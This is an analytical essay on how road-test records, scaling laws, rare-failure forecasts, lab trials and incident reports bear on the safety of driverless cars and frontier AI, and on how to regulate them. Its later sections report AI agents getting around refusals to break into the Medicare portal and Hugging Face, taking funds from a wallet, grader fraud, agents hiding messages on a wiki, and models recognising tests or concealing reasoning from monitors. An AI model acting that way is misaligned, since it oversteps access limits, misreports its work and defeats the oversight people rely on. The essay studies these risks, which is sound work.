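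Some companies and analysts instead point to falling numbers of disengagements, in which a human safety driver takes over from the software. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) argues that this trend is a poor measure of safety. As the software improves, safety drivers may trust it more and react less readily when it fails. A company that regulators judge by disengagements also has a reason to discourage its drivers from taking over.

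The level of detail in the record also matters. A car's safety monitor can brake when there is no danger or fail to brake when there is. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that if a log records only that the monitor failed, and not which of these errors it made, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can become overconfident.

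### When more miles without failure lower confidence

An assessor may also doubt that the trials are independent, for example because a fleet keeps to the same easy streets in good weather. Faulty monitoring can produce a long clean record if it misses failures.

Suppose an assessor considers three possibilities for a driverless car. The assessor gives a 75% chance that the car fails on one trip in 10,000, which is acceptable, and a 20% chance that it fails on one trip in 100, which is not. In both cases the trips are independent. The remaining 5% is the chance that the car also fails on one trip in 100 in general use, but its test trips are so alike that they all succeed or all fail. In that third case, the car has a 99% chance of a perfect test record, however long the test lasts.

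| Trips without failure | Confidence that the car is acceptable |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 100 | 86% |
| 500 | 93% |
| 10,000 | 85% |
| 50,000 | 9% |

If the trips are independent, the first 500 without a failure almost rule out an unacceptable car. After that, the record starts to look too good. An acceptable car would have had about five failures in 50,000 trips, so a perfect record over that many trips is better explained by a test that could not have found failures.

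Salako and Zhao prove more generally that if an assessor allows any chance that successes tend to follow successes, and makes the worst assumptions consistent with the stated beliefs, confidence eventually falls towards zero as the clean record grows. Their companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), extends the analysis to driverless cars and finds cases where a record with some failures would justify more confidence than one with none.

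The fall in the example happens because the assessor ruled out the possibility that the car fails less than once in 10,000 trips, so it is not a reason to distrust every good record. Preliminary results from Salako and Zhao suggest that the problem is much smaller if the assessor has some confidence that the software contains no faults. Repeating easy trips cannot resolve the doubt, so testers should vary their tests and check that those tests can detect failures.

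### California's permits and the suspension of Cruise

In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), Koopman and Wagner describe the same circular problem that regulators faced with field releases of engineered organisms. Uncertainty about safety counts against allowing large-scale use, but only large-scale use can remove that uncertainty. Koopman and Wagner propose relying on a combination of testing, sound engineering, feedback after release and a good company safety culture.

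California allows driverless cars onto its roads in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for public use. A separate commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. Each company must specify where, how fast and in what weather its cars will drive, and needs approval to go beyond those limits.

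In 2025, the DMV proposed a minimum test distance of 50,000 miles for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. An average human driver in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo operates would have about a 71% chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash. A test of that length can expose a very bad car, but a clean result can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver.

The best-known suspension concerned Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car then began pulling over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public use. It found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented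 safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had not at first shown officials the part of the video in which the car dragged her. Cruise disputed this. Lawyers hired by Cruise later concluded that its staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging.

The number of crashes alone would not have justified the suspension. Cruise had driven about five million miles without a human driver. At the rate in Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco, human drivers would have had about two serious-injury crashes over that distance. In its recall of 950 cars that November, Cruise estimated that a similar accident would happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. If so, the chance that its record would have included one was 5% to 39%.

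The way the accident happened was a better reason for the suspension, since any car in the fleet could have made the same mistake. The DMV's complaint about the video was an even better reason, because staged deployment works only if regulators learn what went wrong at each stage, and they depend on the company for most of that information. The DMV also suspended only Cruise, which it had reason to distrust, while Waymo kept driving. In 2010, by contrast, the US government halted deepwater drilling by every operator. Cruise never resumed driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding its taxi business in December 2024.

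Other governments have made different choices. A 2025 Texas law requires companies to obtain state authorization but lets them certify for themselves that their cars meet the requirements. The state can suspend the authorization if the cars endanger the public. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires driverless cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. These notices could provide the same kind of evidence as the school bus incidents, before anyone is hurt.

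### Whether delay costs lives

If driverless cars are already safer than human drivers, keeping them off the road causes injuries. Waymo cites a RAND study, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars have prevented 841 injury crashes. If Waymo halted its service for six months and people drove the same distance themselves, at 4 million miles a week, there would be about 320 more injury crashes, including about 21 with a serious injury or a death.

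That condition matters because a taxi that replaces a train journey adds a car to the road, and taxis also travel empty between passengers. On Waymo's figures, its service still prevents injury crashes as long as more than about 18% of its miles replace human driving. That threshold is easy to meet, so the argument against halting Waymo's existing service is strong.

It is much weaker for a company without such a record, and for Waymo's cars in snow, where their advantage is unknown. It is also weaker for updates. If a regulator asks for longer tests of a new version, the old version can usually keep driving, so the public loses only the update's improvement. That loss can still be serious when the update corrects a known danger, as it did with the school buses.

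## Whether smaller and earlier AI models predict frontier models

A driverless car does the same job after a software update, but a new frontier model may be able to do work that no earlier model could. Before its release, evidence about the new model has to come from narrow AI systems, smaller models built in the same way, and earlier frontier models.

### Narrow systems and general-purpose agents

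A general-purpose agent is a frontier model that answers questions and also takes actions, such as running code, browsing the web or sending email. The safety records of other AI systems, such as Waymo's taxis and the software that helps radiologists read scans, support only a few conclusions about agents.

A driverless taxi has one task, so each mile is evidence about the next, while an AI agent's record is spread over thousands of tasks. Suppose a model has answered 10 million queries without a serious failure. By the rule of three, its overall failure rate is below about one in 3.3 million. But if only one query in 100,000 concerned dangerous microbes, the record contains 100 such queries, and the upper limit on the failure rate for those queries is 3%.

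A car company can also restrict its cars to certain streets, speeds and weather. People can ask a general-purpose model about any subject in many languages, and its developer cannot list all their questions in advance.

The harm an agent can do depends on its tools. A model might have a clean record as a chatbot, where a person reads each answer before acting on it, and then be given access to a company's email and servers. The chatbot record is still evidence of how often the model makes mistakes, but not of how much harm those mistakes cause when nobody checks them.

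A language model's failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to its failure rate under attack. Many people try to get harmful output from language models, often with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. They keep trying until something works and then share it. Other drivers, by contrast, seldom try to make a Waymo car crash.

Driverless taxis and general-purpose agents differ most in their worst cases. A taxi crash usually kills a few people at most, and regulators can halt the fleet afterwards. The accidents people fear from general-purpose agents include help with biological weapons and break-ins at many computer networks at once. Even a long record of safe taxi rides is no evidence of a limit on how severe those accidents could be.

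Ordinary software faults do carry over. Like Waymo's cars, all copies of a model share the same flaws, and the first attempt to fix a flaw may fail.

People's tendency to trust a machine too much also carries over from earlier AI systems to frontier models, because it depends more on the people than on the machine. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions supposedly from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. General-purpose models may worsen this problem, since people often consult them about subjects they don't know well enough to spot a mistake.

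### Scaling laws

Smaller general-purpose models resemble a frontier model much more closely. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average, over all the predicted tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain.

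In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

In this formula, known as a scaling law, L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model grew, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. These values give the following losses.

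| Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 million | 14 billion | 2.68 | 14.6 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 6.9 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.75 | 5.8 |

Each row represents about 10,000 times as much computing as the row above it. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing. The engineers who scaled up nuclear reactors in the 1960s had no comparable method.

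But the loss is an average over all tokens, and an important ability may affect very few of them. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a hard chemistry problem, and a smaller model gives the right answer a probability of 1% while a larger one gives it 99%. The average loss falls by ln 99 divided by a million, or about 0.000005. That drop is too small to see on a graph, though the model has gone from nearly always wrong to nearly always right on these problems. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) makes the same objection, that averaging token losses hides information about what a model can do.

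### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Arithmetic was one of their examples. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on problems such as adding three-digit numbers, while the 13-billion-parameter version scored much higher.

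Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the accuracy per token raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
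| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

As models get larger, their accuracy per token may improve steadily while their score on a test that gives no credit for near misses stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two such scoring methods.

They were right about many of the jumps, and safety testers can use their finding to look for partial progress in small models before the final score rises. But the all-or-nothing score can still be the one that matters, because a program for breaking into a computer may not work at all if one line is wrong. Testers also have to know which ability to measure. And according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), choosing the measure carefully removes only some of the irregularity.

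Some trends reverse, so extrapolating from smaller models can get the direction of change wrong. In one test, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise given what the gambler knew, not whether it won. OpenAI reported in 2023 that among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on this test, but that GPT-4 did very well.

### How often small models predict larger ones

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on whether the losses of small models predict how well larger ones perform particular tasks. Performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend.

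*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trained a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for less flexible scaling laws that assume an S-shaped curve. It also worked on families of models that were not in its training data. This is an advance in predicting ordinary benchmark scores, but the network was trained on openly available models and relies partly on accuracy that researchers have already observed. Its low average error is therefore weak evidence that it could predict a dangerous ability that no available model has begun to show.

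*Small-Scale Experiments* reports that models with the same perplexity tend to have the same abilities, even when researchers could not have named those abilities beforehand. One model's record can therefore be good evidence about another with the same perplexity. The finding is much less useful for a frontier model with a perplexity that no earlier model has reached.

It also applies only to pretraining. Developers then train their models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results on tasks such as writing code. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, explains that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not reflect this later stage. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, lists his figures for four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's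 version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but only the third-highest score. Models with similar loss after pretraining can differ greatly in what they can do, so GPT-4o's safety record would have been weak evidence about o3's safety.

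### The faster fall in loss since early 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast.

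OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that the company's models began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems when it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Reaching that loss from GPT-4.5's 0.876 would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate, but would take about nine months at the later one. The company writes that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

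OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in small part to AI doing the research. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the delayed improvements all at once. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reports a suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. He doubts this, though the sample of code is small.

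The delayed improvements are the most convincing explanation, since they fit OpenAI's own account and need no new cause. If that is right, the pace may slow again. But a regulator who had relied on the trend up to the end of 2025 would have been badly wrong about 2026. A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of data, as long as developers keep their methods the same. It does not predict when they will find better methods or how much computing power they will buy.

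OpenAI expects further major abilities to appear when loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. At the recent rate, loss would take about five or six months to fall from 0.76 to that range. The company does not know what the abilities will be and concedes that it may not be testing for them.

### Forecasting rare failures

Prediction is also necessary when the model stays the same, because developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while the public may send it billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for extrapolating from small-scale tests to use at that larger scale.

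A model can give different answers to the same query. If it refuses a dangerous request 999 times and complies once, a tester who tries the request a single time will almost certainly see a refusal. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour, which in this example is 0.1%. These small probabilities are a kind of near miss, and they contain much more information than a count of zero failures.

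Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the highest probability rises as the number of queries grows. Jones and colleagues found that each time the number of queries rises tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks in magnitude by a roughly constant factor. They estimate that factor from the ten most dangerous queries in the test.

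Suppose that the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of 0.1%. The base-10 logarithms of these probabilities are −4 and −3, so the tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm by three quarters. If the same factor holds, the logarithms for the most dangerous query in 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million are −2.25, −1.69 and −1.27.

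| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% |

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and versions of both models from before safety training. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how likely the most effective query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to elicit such instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time. With 900 test queries and a deployment of 90,000, misuse forecasts were that accurate 86% of the time.

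Some forecasts missed by much more, and the typical error across all settings was a factor of about 50. A forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method that extrapolated from average queries rather than the most dangerous ones.

To save computation, most of the tests measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the most dangerous query would work more than half the time. They also tried the method on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down. The average error was only five percentage points, but a model may act differently when it isn't choosing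 between two given options.

The method is a clear improvement on counting failures, at least for misuse that testers already know how to recognise. But Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would mean a factor of a million. They also assumed that later queries resemble the test queries, whereas attackers change their approach when it fails. And the method forecasts only what more use of the same model will reveal, not how the next model will behave.

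### Models that recognise tests

Forecasts from tests depend on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is becoming less safe. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because they noticed that the setting looked fake or that the task was a trap.

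On Anthropic's automated measure of misaligned behaviour, where a lower score is better, the small Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. If these scores are accurate, larger models behave better, and a small model's record would exaggerate the danger of a large one. But Kaplan warned, according to IT之家, that models have also become more aware of being tested. This could account for some of the improvement, which makes it hard to compare models of different sizes.

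Safeguards can also weaken as models get larger. Developers monitor many models by reading the reasoning the models write out before answering. Kaplan acknowledges that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Monitoring that caught nearly every problem in a small model may therefore miss more in a large one.

### A laboratory trial with mid-2025 models

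Many people fear that AI will help beginners make biological weapons. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested one part of this fear, whether language models help beginners do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models included the best from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the summer of 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

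Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three central tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Four of the participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of those without it (6.6%).

The models may still have helped people in the trial. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

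So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they actually saw in the internet group, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

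Anthropic has since reached more worrying conclusions about newer models. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated the model as having reached the lower of two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers weapons that already exist. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. Both judgments are compatible with the trial's results, because the trial involved earlier models and complete beginners, and left out tasks such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

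How far the trial's result still applies in late 2026 depends on why the participants failed. They struggled partly with skills that people learn by watching and practising, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Improvements in written advice may not help much with such skills, so this part of the result could hold for some time.

Other failures came from the models. When participants tried to assemble DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models could avoid those mistakes, and users could learn to ask better questions. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst risk from frontier models.

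If the models of mid-2025 had doubled beginners' success, it would be reasonable to expect stronger models to help at least as much, unless new safeguards blocked it. The lack of a clear benefit from weaker models is much weaker evidence that stronger ones give none. The trial is a good reason to doubt that high scores on biology tests translate directly into laboratory skill, but not to relax safeguards on Opus 5.5 or Mythos 5.2.

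A new trial would be more informative, but it would have to be faster as well as larger. The results came out in February 2026, about six months after the last laboratory session in August 2025.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI once tried to use smaller models to test whether a larger one was safe to release. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It then released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

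Between releases of GPT-2, OpenAI monitored public use and worked with outside researchers, and by November it had found no strong evidence of misuse. This was weak evidence of safety, because nobody could count how much text came from GPT-2, and few propagandists would use a small model that wrote poor propaganda. The lack of observed misuse at 124 million parameters could not show what people would do with a model that wrote well.

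Direct comparisons of the GPT-2 versions were more useful. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of texts written by each version. The average score out of ten was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full 1.5-billion version. Because credibility rose little in the last step, experience with the 774-million version was relevant to the decision about the full one. The larger gap between the 355-million version and the full one would have been a reason not to skip the step between them.

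OpenAI had less to gain from delaying the full GPT-2 because outsiders could build models of the same size. Two computer science graduates from Brown University released one in August 2019. OpenAI also could not withdraw a version once people had downloaded it. A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can stop the service if people misuse it, so a staged release is more valuable now than it was for GPT-2.

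### Europe's rule for similar models

The European Union's rules for AI let developers apply some safety findings about one model to another. Developers can show that they meet their duties under its AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. For models that could cause large-scale harm, the Code lightens some duties if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

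The reference model has normally been through the Code's full risk assessment. The company must know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards, which the Code presumes if the company built it. There must also be no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. The company then compares the two models for one type of risk at a time, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The new model qualifies if:

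- the company does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause that harm;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or small gains that do not materially increase the risk;
- the company knows of no difference in design, abilities, behaviour, uses or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk is higher.

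A company that meets these conditions does not have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk, or give outside researchers free access to the model after release to look for the risk. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company also does not have to publish a summary of its safety report. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe enough for that role, the company has six months to find another or take on the full duties.

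The benchmark condition is the most important because it allows a stronger model's record to be applied to a weaker model, but seldom the reverse. A new frontier model with much greater abilities would not qualify. The rule is mainly useful for smaller versions of an assessed model and for minor updates, where repeating every test would take evaluators away from more dangerous models.

However, a weaker model is not always safer. Haiku 5.5 had a worse score for misaligned behaviour than larger models in the same family, and a small model may have weaker safeguards against jailbreaks. Under the Code, differences in behaviour and safeguards count, but only if the company knows about them. A company that looks less carefully will find fewer differences, and the exemption removes the independent evaluators who might have found the rest.

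Outsiders cannot easily tell how often companies have used the exemption, since a model that fully qualifies needs no published summary. Publishing the benchmark comparison each time would take companies little effort, and requiring it would let other researchers check whether the two models are as similar as the company believes.

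## The dispute over restricting frontier AI

The European rule helps only when a new model resembles an older one. When a model can do much more than its predecessors, governments face what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". The abilities of general-purpose AI grow quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no specific policy recommendations.

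### The incidents of 2026

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its models misbehaved. According to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), most happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them only months later. In one June case, an internal model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Its written reasoning repeatedly raised the question of whether this was ethical. In another case, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet online and made a payment from it, having reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

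In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to solve a test question. Martin (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* that OpenAI did not know until Hugging Face told it weeks later. Mint's *‘Jailbreak-like...’* describes an earlier warning from an independent researcher, who found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. Anthropic also said in July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests.

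The best-documented case is the breach of a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the portal and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed the agency's address for tips from the public, where nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", while the prime minister called the situation "obviously unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

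### What small incidents reveal about larger harms

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the 19 cases, even though OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI gives priority to new kinds of misbehaviour when it chooses what to publish, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), and a single published case can cover many runs; one involves 27 altered summaries. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* notes that OpenAI itself warned that the reports do not reflect how often its models misbehave.

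The cases are better evidence of how a serious accident could begin. At both the Medicare portal and the hospital data site, the agent was refused and looked for a way around the refusal. An agent that did the same at a power company could cause much more damage. As with the Shuttle's O-rings, a small loss is reassuring only if something reliable limited it. The Medicare breach did little harm mainly because the portal held aggregate statistics. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government stopped the agent.

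The incidents may also have a common cause. OpenAI uses AI models to grade the work of other models during training. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued in September that when a grader fails to detect cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely to recur. In the hospital data case, the grader marked some of the model's responses as correct. On 6 October, according to Forlini, a grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports. A fault in one grader could therefore spread the same bad behaviour to every copy of a model.

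These incidents are weaker evidence about the models that customers use. The Medicare agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, and most of the other cases also arose during development and testing. OpenAI has since cut its models off from the live internet during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring, so even its internal models now work under different conditions. The incidents also provide almost no information about the risk of biological weapons, where the main fear is that a person will deliberately use a model to cause harm.

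### Resilience instead of limits

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose drastic limits on AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are personal judgments, which often differ by orders of magnitude, because forecasters have neither past cases, as insurers do for car crashes, nor a precise model, as poker players do for a deck of cards.

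This objection is sound. In the earlier example of a one-year pause, the best decision changed as the chance of a hidden flaw rose from 0.2% to 2%, so forecasts that differ by a factor of ten or more cannot settle whether to pause. But the objection applies equally to anyone who is confident that the risk is negligible.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Supporters of limits can reply that accidents affect people who never agreed to the risk. For example, Australians were not asked whether an OpenAI agent could practise its research skills on their government's websites.

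The two favour resilience (the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it) over limits. Their proposals include early warning systems, stronger defences against cyberattacks, protection for whistleblowers and mandatory reporting of harmful events. Restricting access to dangerous biological materials, for example, works against terrorists whether or not they use AI.

They expect attempts to keep powerful models in a few hands to fail, because the knowledge is widespread, training costs are falling, and malicious developers can ignore licensing rules. If such attempts succeeded, many products would depend on the same few models, creating a serious common-cause risk, since an attacker who found one flaw could exploit it in all of those products. The point about malicious developers is less relevant to the incidents of 2026, which involved two of the best-known AI companies, both of which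 a licensing agency could easily have found.

The incidents are a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that the risks of AI come mainly from its deployment, and that organisations adopt it slowly where mistakes are dangerous. To show why caution is sensible, they cite a sepsis-detection tool made by the company Epic, which seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Yet in 2026, agents that developers were still training or testing reached other organisations' computers. Slow adoption by customers would not have prevented those breaches.

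Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the breaches did little damage and that better security would have stopped them. Resilience is a good answer to harms of that size, but it is much less useful against an accident from which society could not recover. Their case therefore depends on such an accident being very unlikely, yet they say nobody can estimate that kind of probability. They do advise governments to prepare to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

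### Rules that produce evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a government that waits for strong evidence may make that evidence harder to get. Companies control much of the information and have reasons to keep it private. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Lawyers commonly advise engineers not to put dangers in writing, because opponents could use the documents against the company in court.

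Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules immediately, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments and incident reports. By their count, the United States had adopted only one as of February 2025, a government institute that studies AI risks.

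Opponents object that the paperwork would burden developers and lead to harsher rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading companies have already promised to do much of this work, and that harsher rules would follow only if the new information persuaded lawmakers. The first reply is convincing for large companies, but the second is too optimistic because officials can misread a report or react to a single alarming case. Even so, withholding information would be an odd way to protect the public from bad decisions.

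They are less persuasive when they compare calls for evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's tactics. By 1965, researchers had compared death rates among large numbers of smokers and non-smokers, and nobody has similar data about AI catastrophes. They also point out that five of the 17 signatories of a 2024 paper on "evidence-based" AI policy had company ties that the paper did not list. Those ties are a reason to read the paper closely, but they do not refute its claim that highly committal policies need strong evidence.

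The events of 2026 support the case for mandatory reports. The public learned about several incidents only because a victim or an outside researcher noticed them, or because OpenAI chose to publish them. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks about agents that were using the wiki as a message board. OpenAI has since argued that decisions about AI's future should draw on evidence that outsiders can examine.

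Narayanan and Kapoor want many of the same rules. The remaining disagreement is about what governments should do if a dangerous model is ready before the evidence is available. *Radical Optionality* argues that, whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about AI, governments should build up their capacity to regulate it now so that they can act later.

### A halt until developers can show safety

In March 2023, an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write safety protocols to ensure that such systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In October 2025, a statement from the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong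 public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely.

Staged deployment works only if a small failure comes before a large one, and the argument for a halt starts from this weakness. A very capable model could recognise tests, behave well during them and later escape its developers' control. Weaker models would have good records because they could not escape, and the capable model would have a good record until it escaped. If the result were irreversible, people could not use what they had learned from it. On this view, developers must show that a model is safe before they train it.

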